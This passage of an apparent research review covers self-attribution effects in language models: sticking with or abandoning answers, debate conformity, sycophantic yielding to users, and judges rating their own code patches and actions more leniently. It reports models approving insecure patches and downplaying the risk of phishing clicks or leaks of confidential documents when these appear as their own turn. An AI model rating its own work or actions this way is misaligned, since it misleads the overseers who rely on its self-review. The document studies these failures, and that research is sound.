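The anonymous arguments made the models switch in 48.7% of cases on average, and the self-attributed ones in 55.7%. The rate rose for all seven models, but by very different amounts:

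| Model | Anonymous | "Produced by you" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B switched almost every time anyway, so its rate could hardly rise. Gemma-4-26B had plenty of room and still barely moved.

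So "you wrote this" can also pull a model away from the answer it has just given, which means the label does more than make the model stick to its current answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that the model defers to its supposed earlier reasoning for the sake of consistency. But the label also implies that the model once reached a different answer to the same question, which would be a good reason for doubt if it were true. The model had actually argued for a wrong option because it was instructed to, and the prompt left that out. No version of the prompt named another model as the author, so the extra 7 points might come from naming any source at all.

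The researchers varied who actually wrote the argument, without telling the model. With ten-sentence anonymous arguments, models switched on average in 50.2% of cases when they had written the argument themselves and in 48.6% when another model had. The direction of the difference varied by model. GPT-5.1 switched more often in response to its own arguments than to other models' (21.3% against 15.5%), while Llama-3.3-70B switched less often in response to its own (79.3% against 83.3%).

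The quality of the arguments most likely explains these differences. GPT-5.1's arguments also persuaded other models. When the researchers picked the most effective argument for each question, 24.4% came from GPT-5.1, the largest share of any model. The model being tested accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often models switched, while the source of the argument accounted for 12.0%. These results show no sign that models generally favour their own text when nothing identifies it as theirs.

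### Debates with and without names

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The prompts usually label each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates that had these labels with anonymous debates that didn't.

In the main experiments, five agents with the same weights each saw their own previous answer and one peer's. When the two answers disagreed, the researchers counted how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). If the agents are identical and no names are shown, neither answer should have an advantage on average.

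They model an agent's beliefs as counts for each option. A visible answer adds to the count for its option, and the amount it adds may depend on whose answer it is. If α stands for the counts before the update and w for the added weights, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(α for peer's answer − α for own answer) + (w for peer − w for self)] / total count after the update.

Removing the names should make the two weights equal. The effect of the names is therefore measured by how much conformity minus obstinacy changes between named and anonymous debates.

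Names usually shifted models towards the peer's answer. Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions and found this shift in 18 of the 20 combinations. It was most extreme for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With names, the model adopted the peer's answer after 80.0% of disagreements and repeated its own after 19.2%. Without names, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%. Much of this deference was harmful. In the same test, removing the names reduced the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, but the rate of switching from wrong to right by only 14.9%.

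Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B. On school maths problems, it repeated its own answer more often than it adopted the peer's in both conditions, and adding names widened the gap from 0.157 to 0.302.

That gap of 0.157 without names is a problem for the method, because it should be close to zero if anonymity made the two answers interchangeable. Llama-3.1-8B had an equally large gap in favour of its own answers on the anonymous medical questions. Noise might explain part of this, or the agents may have told the answers apart by something other than names, such as order or wording. The drop for Qwen2.5-32B is too large for this problem to change the conclusion, but the smaller effects are less certain.

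This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found that labelling an answer "yours" made Gemma more likely to keep it and labelling it "another model's" did not, but the situations differ. A debating agent always sees a competing answer when its conformity is measured, and the debate format encourages it to reconsider. This is closer to Gemma facing opposing advice than to Gemma seeing an answer that nobody has challenged.

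### Yielding to a user

Users also challenge models, and a model may then defer because of who is objecting, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) presented the same counterargument to a model in two ways. They collected questions that two models had answered differently, each with written reasoning. In the conversational version, the tested model's answer appeared as its earlier turn, and the user replied with the other model's full reasoning. In the judging version, a single message contained the question and both answers, and the tested model had to pick the more accurate one.

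On average, the eight models adopted the competing answer in 56.1% of cases in conversation and 43.6% as judges. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it less often in conversation (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%). The extra switching in conversation included giving up correct answers as well as fixing mistakes. GPT-4.1 gave up correct answers in 23.5% of cases in conversation and 13.4% as a judge, and wrong answers in 49.0% of cases in conversation and 39.7% as a judge.

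The model was therefore more likely to give up an answer in its own turn after a user objected than to reject the same answer in a neutral comparison. Placing an answer in the assistant turn may still make the model more likely to keep it, but any such effect was too weak to offset the other changes in the conversational version, which added an objecting user and put the objection last.

The form of the objection mattered even more. The models adopted the other answer in 24.1% of cases when the user asked them to assess some reasoning but supplied only that answer's letter, and in 84.5% when the user wrote "The answer should be C". Neither message contained an argument. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 4.2% to 71.0%.

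### Could one rule about speakers explain both?

The counts used by Choi and colleagues suggest a rule that might explain both persistence and yielding. Under this rule, every visible answer adds weight to the option it names, and the amount depends only on who gave the answer. As an invented example, suppose a model has 3 counts for A and 1 for B, and its own earlier answer and an adviser's answer each add 4 to the option they name.

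| What the model sees | Counts for A and B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 3 and 1 | 0.75 |
| Its own answer, A | 7 and 1 | 0.88 |
| The adviser's answer, B | 3 and 5 | 0.38 |
| Both answers | 7 and 5 | 0.58 |

This model changes its earlier answer when that answer is hidden and keeps it when it is visible, as Gemma usually did. If the adviser's answer adds 8 instead, the model changes its answer in both cases, as GPT-4o usually did.

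The rule even produces an overreaction to disagreement. An agreeing adviser with a weight of 4 would raise confidence from 0.75 to 0.875, exactly as Bayes' rule would for advice of 70% accuracy. An opposing adviser with the same weight would lower it by 0.375, twice the fall under Bayes' rule. Kumaran and colleagues propose two mechanisms: a bias towards one's own visible answers and a general oversensitivity to contradiction. Their statistical model made better predictions with separate weights for opposing and supporting advice. The example shows that such an asymmetry can also arise when a model averages opinions instead of multiplying probabilities, as it should.

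The rule fails when reactions to the same speaker differ. The same user wrote "The answer should be C" and passed on a bare letter for assessment, but the two messages drew different reactions. An original answer attributed to another language model did not influence Gemma. Opposing advice from another language model influenced it strongly, even at coin-toss accuracy, so no fixed weight for "another model" fits both results.

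More evidence against it comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which replayed the same committed answer to eleven models with and without a line of pushback. A planted rationale for the answer did more to make models keep it when there was no pushback than when there was. In the example above, extra counts for A would have the opposite pattern, since four more would raise confidence by 0.04 when the model sees only its own answer and by 0.10 when it also sees the adviser's. The study also found that the models that yielded most to an opposing opinion were not generally the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge, so yielding may not be a single tendency.

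A rule based on the speaker's role in the exchange would fit more of the evidence. Whoever gave the answer under discussion tends to repeat it if nobody objects and to concede if someone objects firmly, while people who didn't give it have no reason to defend it. A model could learn this from human dialogue without treating itself as special. To test this, researchers could show Gemma a user's first answer and have it write that user's final answer. If seeing the first answer made the simulated user as likely to stick to it as Gemma is to stick to its own visible answer, Gemma would be applying the bias to speakers in general, including itself.

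## Judging the same text as the model's own turn or as the user's

In most of these experiments, the model only had to keep or change a short answer. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate longer work, mainly code patches, and moved it from the user's turn to the model's. Models often rated the same patch higher when it appeared in their own turn, which the researchers call self-attribution bias. A long patch also contains signs of who wrote it that a single-letter answer lacks, so the move may raise a model's ratings of its own patches more than its ratings of other models' patches.

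### One patch in three formats

Each format presents a patch and asks how correct it is:

| Format | Where the patch stands | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In the user's message, in a new conversation | A rating of "a proposed code patch" |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | A rating of "the above patch" |
| Same turn | In the reply that also contains the rating | A patch, then a rating of "your patch" |

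In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and the rating in a single reply, although the paper's limitations section instead describes patches from runs in which nobody had asked for a rating. This format also uses the label "your patch", so it attributes the patch to the model by both position and label. For code, the previous-turn format relies on position alone.

The researchers varied a patch's actual author independently of the turn it appeared in. Models rated their own patches and other models' patches, both in a user's message and in an assistant turn.

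The paper gives a total of ten models but lists eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1; Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro; and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and two open GPT-OSS models. GPT-4o is probably the extra one, since the appendix ranks ten models and omits it.

The models judged several kinds of material:

- Patches for faults from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in public software projects. The researchers chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.
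- Patches that all contained a security flaw. Models rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
- Actions on a computer, such as clicking a link in a phishing email or responding to a genuine system notification. This set has 200 situations, and the actions did not come from the models under test.
- Emails that a model sent in a simulated company, where it could pass confidential documents to outsiders.
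- Multiple-choice questions, and short texts about moral dilemmas.

### Separating good patches from bad ones

A useful rater rates working patches higher than faulty ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well it does this as the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and ratings unrelated to quality give 0.5.

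Suppose three working patches are rated 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and two faulty ones are rated 6 and 3. The working patch has the higher rating in all six pairs of a working and a faulty patch, so AUROC is 1. If every rating rises by one point, AUROC is still 1, because the order is the same. If only the higher-rated faulty patch's rating rises, from 6 to 8, it ties with one working patch and is rated above another. With the tie counted as half, the working patches are ahead in 4.5 of the 6 pairs, and AUROC falls to 0.75.

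When a model rated its own patches for correctness, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the patch appeared in a user's message. When the patch appeared in an assistant turn, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, the model therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in the baseline, 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format.

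Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model these numbers describe. According to the caption of the figure that plots the ratings, GPT-5 rated its own patches, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches for comparison. The main text cites that figure but names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. The drop from 0.99 holds either way, because it compares one model's ratings of its own patches across formats.

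The disagreement between the caption and the main text matters more for the comparison with other models' patches, where AUROC was 0.99 even in the assistant turn. If the caption is right, two raters judged the same patches, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be harder to sway than GPT-5. If the main text is right, one rater judged two sets of patches, and its own patches may have been harder to judge.

A baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for models that rated patches without running any tests. In the wider baseline comparison, most raters seem to have scored GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Near-perfect separation may therefore be specific to the rater and patches in this one result.

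The loss of separation came mainly from faulty patches, whose plotted ratings rose more in the assistant turn than those of working patches. Part of this difference may arise because ratings cannot exceed 10. In the invented example, adding four points to every rating would put all three working patches and the better faulty one at 10. AUROC would again fall to 0.75, even though the rater had become equally generous to every patch.

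All the patches in the security task are insecure, so a more favourable rating is a worse one. Models gave their own patches lower risk scores in the assistant turn and also approved them more often, with the largest increase in approvals in the previous-turn format. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch as in the baseline. This ratio is a poor guide to how many insecure patches a reviewer would let through, because a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% would both be fivefold.

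### Actions that the model did not choose

An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives more detailed results for computer use. Models rated the risk of actions in 65 high-risk situations on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82 before anyone had taken the action, and 61 when the conversation showed that the model had just taken it. Ratings fell by an average of 20.4 points in the previous-turn format and 15.6 in the same-turn format. The abstract reports that models rated the actions 20% less risky, but a fall of 20.4 points from 82 is about 25%.

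These results show an effect of position, but not of actual authorship, because the researchers had chosen the actions. (In one caption, the 2026 paper calls its computer-use ratings on-policy, but its main text and its list of limitations both state that the actions came from elsewhere.)

Coherence pressure could produce such an effect in a simple way. Suppose a link is dangerous with probability 0.8, and a competent assistant clicks 10% of dangerous links and 60% of harmless ones. For someone reading a record of the assistant's work, the click lowers the probability of danger to

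P(dangerous | click) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

A model that reads its own side of the transcript this way will halve its estimate of the danger, even if an experimenter inserted the click. Ortega and colleagues describe this self-delusion.

The computer-use ratings also differ in timing, since the action is hypothetical in the baseline but has already happened in the other formats. Some models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one, and the researchers excluded these cases. Including them might have made the average shift smaller, because a model that rejects the action is presumably not judging it leniently.

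In some cases from the simulated company, the models were rating actions they had taken themselves. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the disclosure appeared in the model's own turn. Across the computer-use settings, reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Random variation should produce about as many in each direction, so it doesn't fully explain the results, but such extreme reversals were not typical.

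It's unclear which of the two assistant-turn formats has the stronger effect. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the same-turn format does, and the fall in AUROC supports this. But the rise in approvals, the essay ratings and the 2025 figures for computer use all suggest that the previous-turn format has the stronger effect.

### The grid of raters and authors

To test whether actual authorship has an effect beyond that of position, the researchers had models rate one another's patches and arranged the results in a grid. Rows are the models that rated the patches, and columns are the models that wrote them. Each cell shows how much the average rating improves when the patches move from the user's message to an earlier assistant turn. On the diagonal, each model rates its own patches.

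The gains came mostly when models rated their own work, for both the correctness and the security risk of code. The same pattern appeared when models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas and rated how harmful the stories were. Many patches by other models gained little or nothing from the change of format. If the baseline prompt had merely invited harsher ratings, those patches should have gained as much as the rater's own.

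A strong diagonal could still arise if some models are easier to sway and also happen to write patches whose ratings change easily. Comparing models in pairs deals with this. Take these invented gains for models A and B:

| Rater | Gain of A's patches | Gain of B's patches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Model A is easier to sway than B overall, and A's patches gain more than B's. Both differences cancel in

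extra = [(2.0 + 1.2) − (0.5 + 0.9)] / 2 = 0.9 points,

because each rater and each author appears once on either side of the minus sign. The remaining 0.9 points arise only when rater and author match. The concentration on the diagonal across many pairs suggests that the real grid contains an extra of this kind, at least for code.

One ambiguity in the paper could weaken this conclusion. In the main text, the off-diagonal cells come from other models' patches placed in the assistant turn, with no indication that another model wrote them. But in the appendix, Khullar and colleagues write that the rater "is told the output was generated by a different model". If the prompts did include such a label, it put other models' patches at a disadvantage, and the grid would mix the effect of the label with the effect of authorship. The prompts printed for the code task contain no such label, which favours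 the main text's description.

The grid means that developers can get a misleadingly good result if they test a model on text it didn't write. Suppose a company plans to have a coding assistant rate its own patches in the same conversation where it writes them. If the company tests this on a fixed set of patches by other models, it may find an AUROC of 0.99. When the assistant rates its own patches in actual use, the AUROC may be closer to 0.9.

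### When other authors' text gained too

Computer use is the clearest exception to the diagonal pattern, since ratings changed substantially with position alone, even for actions that no tested model had chosen. Some models also rated other authors' insecure code or stories about moral dilemmas more favourably when that text appeared in the assistant turn.

The tests on essays and short answers also belong in this section, because the researchers describe them as off-policy. In the 2025 version, when the format presented an open-ended answer as the model's own, models raised their rating in 34.1% of cases, lowered it in 15.9% and left it unchanged in the rest. The average gain was 0.97 points out of 10.

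The results for essays are harder to interpret because the 2026 paper's caption and text seem to conflict. The paper ranks ten models by how much their harm ratings shifted, from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. The caption states that high values mean more self-attribution bias, which would mean that seven of the ten models were harsher on essays presented as their own. But the researchers write elsewhere that models usually rated such essays as less harmful, and that smaller and open models shifted more. The caption probably has the sign reversed, since the numbers fit those statements if they are plain changes in the harm score, with −2.42 meaning a less harmful rating.

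Coherence pressure alone could explain why other authors' text gained, but not why models' own patches gained more than other models' patches in the code tasks. People and earlier training text may provide clearer patterns for how an assistant talks about a link it has clicked than for how it scores a patch, but none of these experiments tests this.

### Anchoring and extra reasoning

A model might rate an option higher just because the conversation has already put it forward, an effect known as anchoring. Researchers can test for this with multiple-choice questions, where they can put forward any of the options. Khullar and colleagues had a model rate every option from 0 to 10, choose one, and rate them all again. In control versions, they put forward each of the other options in place of the model's choice. Anchoring alone would raise the rating of any option put forward by about the same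 amount, so a larger rise for the model's real choice would suggest an effect beyond anchoring.

Models raised their ratings of the options they had chosen, for both correctness and harmlessness. In the 2025 figures for the same-turn format, the correctness rating of the chosen option rose in 65.0% of cases and fell in 29.9%. The harmfulness rating became more favourable in 70.4% of cases in the same-turn format, but in only 48.0% in the previous-turn format, where it became less favourable in 40.8%. The published shares for harmfulness in the previous-turn format add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong.

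These percentages compare an option's second rating with its first, which can make a bias appear where there is none. If the first ratings are noisy, a model will tend to choose options that it favours more than their first ratings suggest. The second ratings of those options will then be higher on average, even if choosing them had no effect.

Comparing the real choice with the control options avoids that problem but creates another. The model chose the option that seemed right, and most of the others seemed wrong. Its confidence in its choice could therefore rise more because the arguments for that option are better, regardless of who proposed it. The researchers partly addressed this with 1,000 invented questions that had no valid answer. Models became highly confident in their choices on these questions too, so the rise doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer. However, a model can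 still prefer one wrong option to another.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it judged the security risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias shrank as the reasoning grew longer. They suggest this is because longer reasoning, which the rater no longer sees, makes the text less exactly on-policy.

### Stating the author in words

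Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's message and changed only whether the prompt attributed them to the rating model, to another model, or to nobody. For a given rater, the average risk scores under these labels were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving a model's own patch into the assistant turn lowered the patch's risk score much more. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from authorship implied by the conversation rather than stated in words.

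This looks like the reverse of what Kumaran and colleagues found, where one sentence naming another model as the author removed the whole advantage of a visible answer. But the two experiments placed the text differently. Kumaran and colleagues apparently left the answer in the assistant turn, so the label contradicted the answer's position. Khullar and colleagues changed the labels only in the user's message, where nothing else in the conversation supports the claim that the rating model wrote the patch.

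The missing version of the experiment would leave a model's own patch in the assistant turn but say that another model wrote it. If the rating then fell back to the baseline, stated authorship would matter, at least where it can override the impression of authorship created by the assistant turn. Labels had more effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where all ten judge models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as someone else's.

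### Is it authorship or familiarity?

For code, the results form a simple pattern:

| Who wrote the patch | In the user's message | In the assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | Little or no special leniency | A clear gain |
| Another model | The point of comparison | Often little or no gain |

Authorship and position each have little effect alone, and the gain comes when the model judges a patch that it wrote and that appears in its own turn. One explanation is that the model recognises familiar text in its own turn as its own, and so judges it more leniently. Khullar and colleagues lean towards this explanation, writing that models seem to recognise their own answers "in some way".

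The main alternative explanation is that the rater favours its own patch only because the text is predictable to it. In its simplest form, this explanation fails because the same familiar text gains little in rating when it appears in the user's message. To explain the result, familiarity would have to affect ratings mainly in the assistant turn.

That is plausible, because the two factors also combine elsewhere. G. and Lindsey found that a model's own text and the assistant position each lower its output entropy, and that the entropy gap between its own text and other models' text is largest in the assistant turn. Their result shows that a model can process its own text differently in its own turn without being asked to identify the author. It doesn't explain the ratings, because low entropy isn't the same as approval of a patch.

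The effect could also work in the opposite direction. A patch by another model may look out of place in the assistant turn, so the rater may not raise its score as it would for any text that fits there. Wang and colleagues found that models' apparent ability to tell their own transcripts from others rests partly on superficial signs that a text is off-policy. If such signs cause the difference in the grid, a rater could produce it by noticing which text doesn't belong, without recognizing its own.

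Comparing the rater's own patches with equally predictable ones by other models would help to separate these explanations. So would testing patches that the rater produced when the sampler happened to pick improbable tokens. If these gained as much as its ordinary patches, low surprise would be a poor explanation. The grid doesn't control for surprise in either way.

Putting a patch in the user's message can also affect its rating. Asking for a rating of a "proposed" patch encourages the rater to look for faults. But the rater may also assume that the user wrote the patch and flatter them with a higher rating, which would inflate the baseline and make the measured bias smaller than the true bias. These influences should affect every author's patches, so they can't produce the diagonal unless they affect the rater's own work more strongly.

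A model that misunderstood a fault when writing a patch may misunderstand it again when rating the patch. It would then be less certain about its own faulty patches than about other models', and a small cue in the prompt can shift an uncertain rating more easily than a firm one. One rater's baseline AUROC of 0.99 is evidence against this for that model, since repeating its earlier misunderstanding should have made it harder to tell its good patches from its bad ones. It remains possible for the other models in the grid.

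### Related tests from 2026

The newest models in the grid date from August 2025. Several later studies are relevant to the result, but none has the same model judge its own finished work both as its own turn and as the user's.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals, and used a program to find an edit to each that fixed the problem without causing another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model also accepted or rejected it, but in a new conversation.

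Models rejected 15.3% of these valid edits when the draft was their own, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points had a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no sign that models defended their own drafts. In a small pilot that used only labels, models accepted 44.3% of edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of edits to a draft labeled as another AI model's.

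This is weaker evidence against the grid than it appears. The author and the outside judge were different models, and the outside judges varied widely in strictness. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they judged, while the authors' rates stayed between 13.7% and 17.5%. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each rater with itself. The tasks also differ, since an edit shows the author where the fault is, while a model rating a patch has to find the fault itself. The four tested models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or mid-range and already old.

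In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted wrong claims in models' reasoning and found that position had a large effect on how models treated them. Models more often named and rejected a claim when it also appeared in a user message, a tool's output or a memory block than when it appeared only in their own reasoning. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements made a significant difference. But the claim then appeared twice, and the repetition may have drawn attention to it. Since none of the tested models had made the errors itself, the study supports an effect of position but can't show an added effect of authorship.

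In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each reviewed their own research papers and those of the other two. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average, and the study found no clear tendency for agents to favour their own papers. Kimi Code, for example, gave its own papers 5.0 on average, Codex's 5.7 and Claude Code's 6.2. Khullar and colleagues' baseline also showed no special leniency. We can't tell from these scores whether Kimi Code would have scored a paper higher if it had appeared in its own earlier turn.

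## Telling the model who wrote the text

A judge model may find clues to a text's real author in the writing, such as favourite phrases, even when only the stated author changes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, avoided this problem by having the judges rate choices instead of prose.

### Twenty story constraints out of two hundred

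Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a feature of style. Each model selected 20 as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. No model wrote the story, so the 300 selections differ only in which sentences they contain.

The selections still reflect each model's preferences. Two random selections share two sentences on average, but two by GPT-5.5 shared about eleven. Mistral Large 3 was much less consistent, with fewer than three shared. A simple program that compared each selection with its five closest matches identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The program could use the other 299 selections and their sources, which the judges did not see.

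The same ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence (whether the sentences fit into one story), tellability (whether that story would have a point) and "dimensionality" (how much the sentences give one another meaning).

### Blind ratings

In the first experiment, the prompt didn't mention an author. Each judge rated all 300 selections three times, for 9,000 ratings in all. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. The gap was significant for Kimi K2.6 (+1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (+0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (+0.51). But Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own selections significantly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

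These gaps are not yet evidence of self-preference, which means rating one's own work higher than its quality warrants. Nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly, so Kimi K2.6 may simply have been right about them. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's generosity + selector's quality + quality of this selection.

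Here β is the self-preference that remains after the other terms account for lenient judges and good selectors. With all ten judges, β was +0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

The researchers left these two judges out because they barely told selections apart. In every category, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. A judge like this can appear to favour its own selections even if it doesn't. Suppose it gives every selection a 6, while the other judges rate its own selections a point below average. The statistical model uses the other judges' ratings to estimate that these selections deserve a point less, so the extra point is counted as favouritism.

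The result of almost exactly zero depends on this exclusion. In a second analysis, the researchers kept all ten judges but allowed the effect to differ in size between them. The average stayed at +0.18, but its confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and +0.44, so it was no longer significant. The effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41 points. The experiment therefore found no self-preference common to these models, but some of them may still favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

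### True and false labels

The second experiment added a label. For each judge, the researchers picked 40 pairs made up of one of its own selections and one by another model. The judge's blind ratings of the two had to lie within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each quality. The judge then saw one selection at a time, and the prompt called it either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. These were the average scores:

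| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

A second statistical model splits these scores into three effects. It starts from 4.48, the score for another model's selection with a true label. Calling the selection the judge's own adds 0.43 points. Having really made the selection adds 0.02. The last term measures whether the label works differently when it is true, and it comes to −0.01:

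4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92.

Only the label had a significant effect. The researchers had matched the pairs to make the effect of the true source small, so finding it near zero is not very informative. The −0.01 is more informative because it means that a false claim of authorship raised the score as much as a true one.

The label affected originality (+0.53) and dimensionality (+0.57) more than coherence (+0.29) and tellability (+0.32). Without the two undiscriminating judges, the overall effect was slightly larger, at 0.47.

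### Inflation and deflation

A gap of 0.43 could mean that judges are generous to their own work, harsh on other models' work, or both. To find out, the researchers compared the labelled scores with the same judge's blind scores. The table shows the change from the blind score under each label. (The gaps are rounded separately.)

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
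| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

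All ten judges scored a selection higher when the prompt called it their own than when it credited another model. Six raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" selections. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5. On average, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, about two thirds of the gap.

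This split is less certain than the gap itself, because the labels came with extra information. The blind prompt mentioned only that the sentences came from a larger pool. The printed example with the "own" label added that the judge had picked them "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". The "other" version probably included the same addition, which could have shifted both labelled scores without affecting the gap.

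Of the two labels, only "another language model" explicitly identifies the selection as a machine's, so some of the deflation could be a penalty for machine work in general. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would help to test this.

The KAIST researchers repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals by the same ten models. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. Expected effectiveness barely changed. A simple bias towards one's own work would have raised feasibility too. Feasibility may have dropped because a judge that finds a proposal more novel also expects it to be harder to carry out.

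### Why the effect needs no recognition

To respond to a label, a judge only has to understand the words "your own" and tend to treat work differently depending on whose it is. It doesn't have to recognise anything in the work, so a newly trained model that had never produced a selection could show the same effect. If the judges had been checking the labels against their own taste, true labels should have worked better than false ones, but they didn't.

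Familiarity doesn't explain the result either, since a judge saw the same 20 sentences under both labels. The researchers suggest that the result depends on whether the judge takes the work to be its own, either by recognising it or from an explicit label. This would fit both experiments if the selections gave too few clues for recognition. But the experiments tested only the label, so they don't show that a judge would favour work it recognised as its own without one.

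The label effect, like the effect of Gemma's visible answers, could also be a form of coherence pressure that the model learned from human writing and applies to any speaker. To test this, a researcher could ask a judge to predict how someone else would rate "her own selection" and "a colleague's selection". If the predicted scores differed by about as much as the judge's own scores do under the two labels, the judge would be applying a general expectation about authors to itself.

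### When the label changed little

The same kind of label hardly mattered in a larger study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, one with no stated author and nine with different stated authors, for 192,000 ratings in all.

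Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer when no author was stated. When the prompt named the model as the author of a statement, agreement fell slightly for three models and rose slightly for o3-mini, whether or not the model had written it. Naming "a person" or "an LLM" as the author moved the scores in the same directions, so the models may have been reacting to any stated author rather than to being named as the author themselves. Agreement was also already so close to 100% that a self-label had little room to raise it.

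On a few topics, the self-label changed how much a model agreed with a statement. Mistral's model agreed with statements on the origin of COVID-19 at 98.3% when the prompt named it as the author, and at about 95% when the prompt named one of the other models. The label had the opposite effect on DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement by Grok 2 in favour of Taiwan's independence, which fell from 50% with no author stated to 0% when the prompt claimed that DeepSeek Reasoner had written it. Its explanation was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

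Nationality had a much stronger effect. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with another pro-independence statement was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", because one wouldn't expect a Chinese author to hold that view. Across all topics, attributing statements to a person from China lowered the model's agreement by about 6 points. Germani and Spitale suggest that models judge a statement partly by whether it fits what its stated author should believe. The label "you" seems to have worked the same way in the Taiwan example, and it made the model harsher on text attributed to it.

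### Names with reputations

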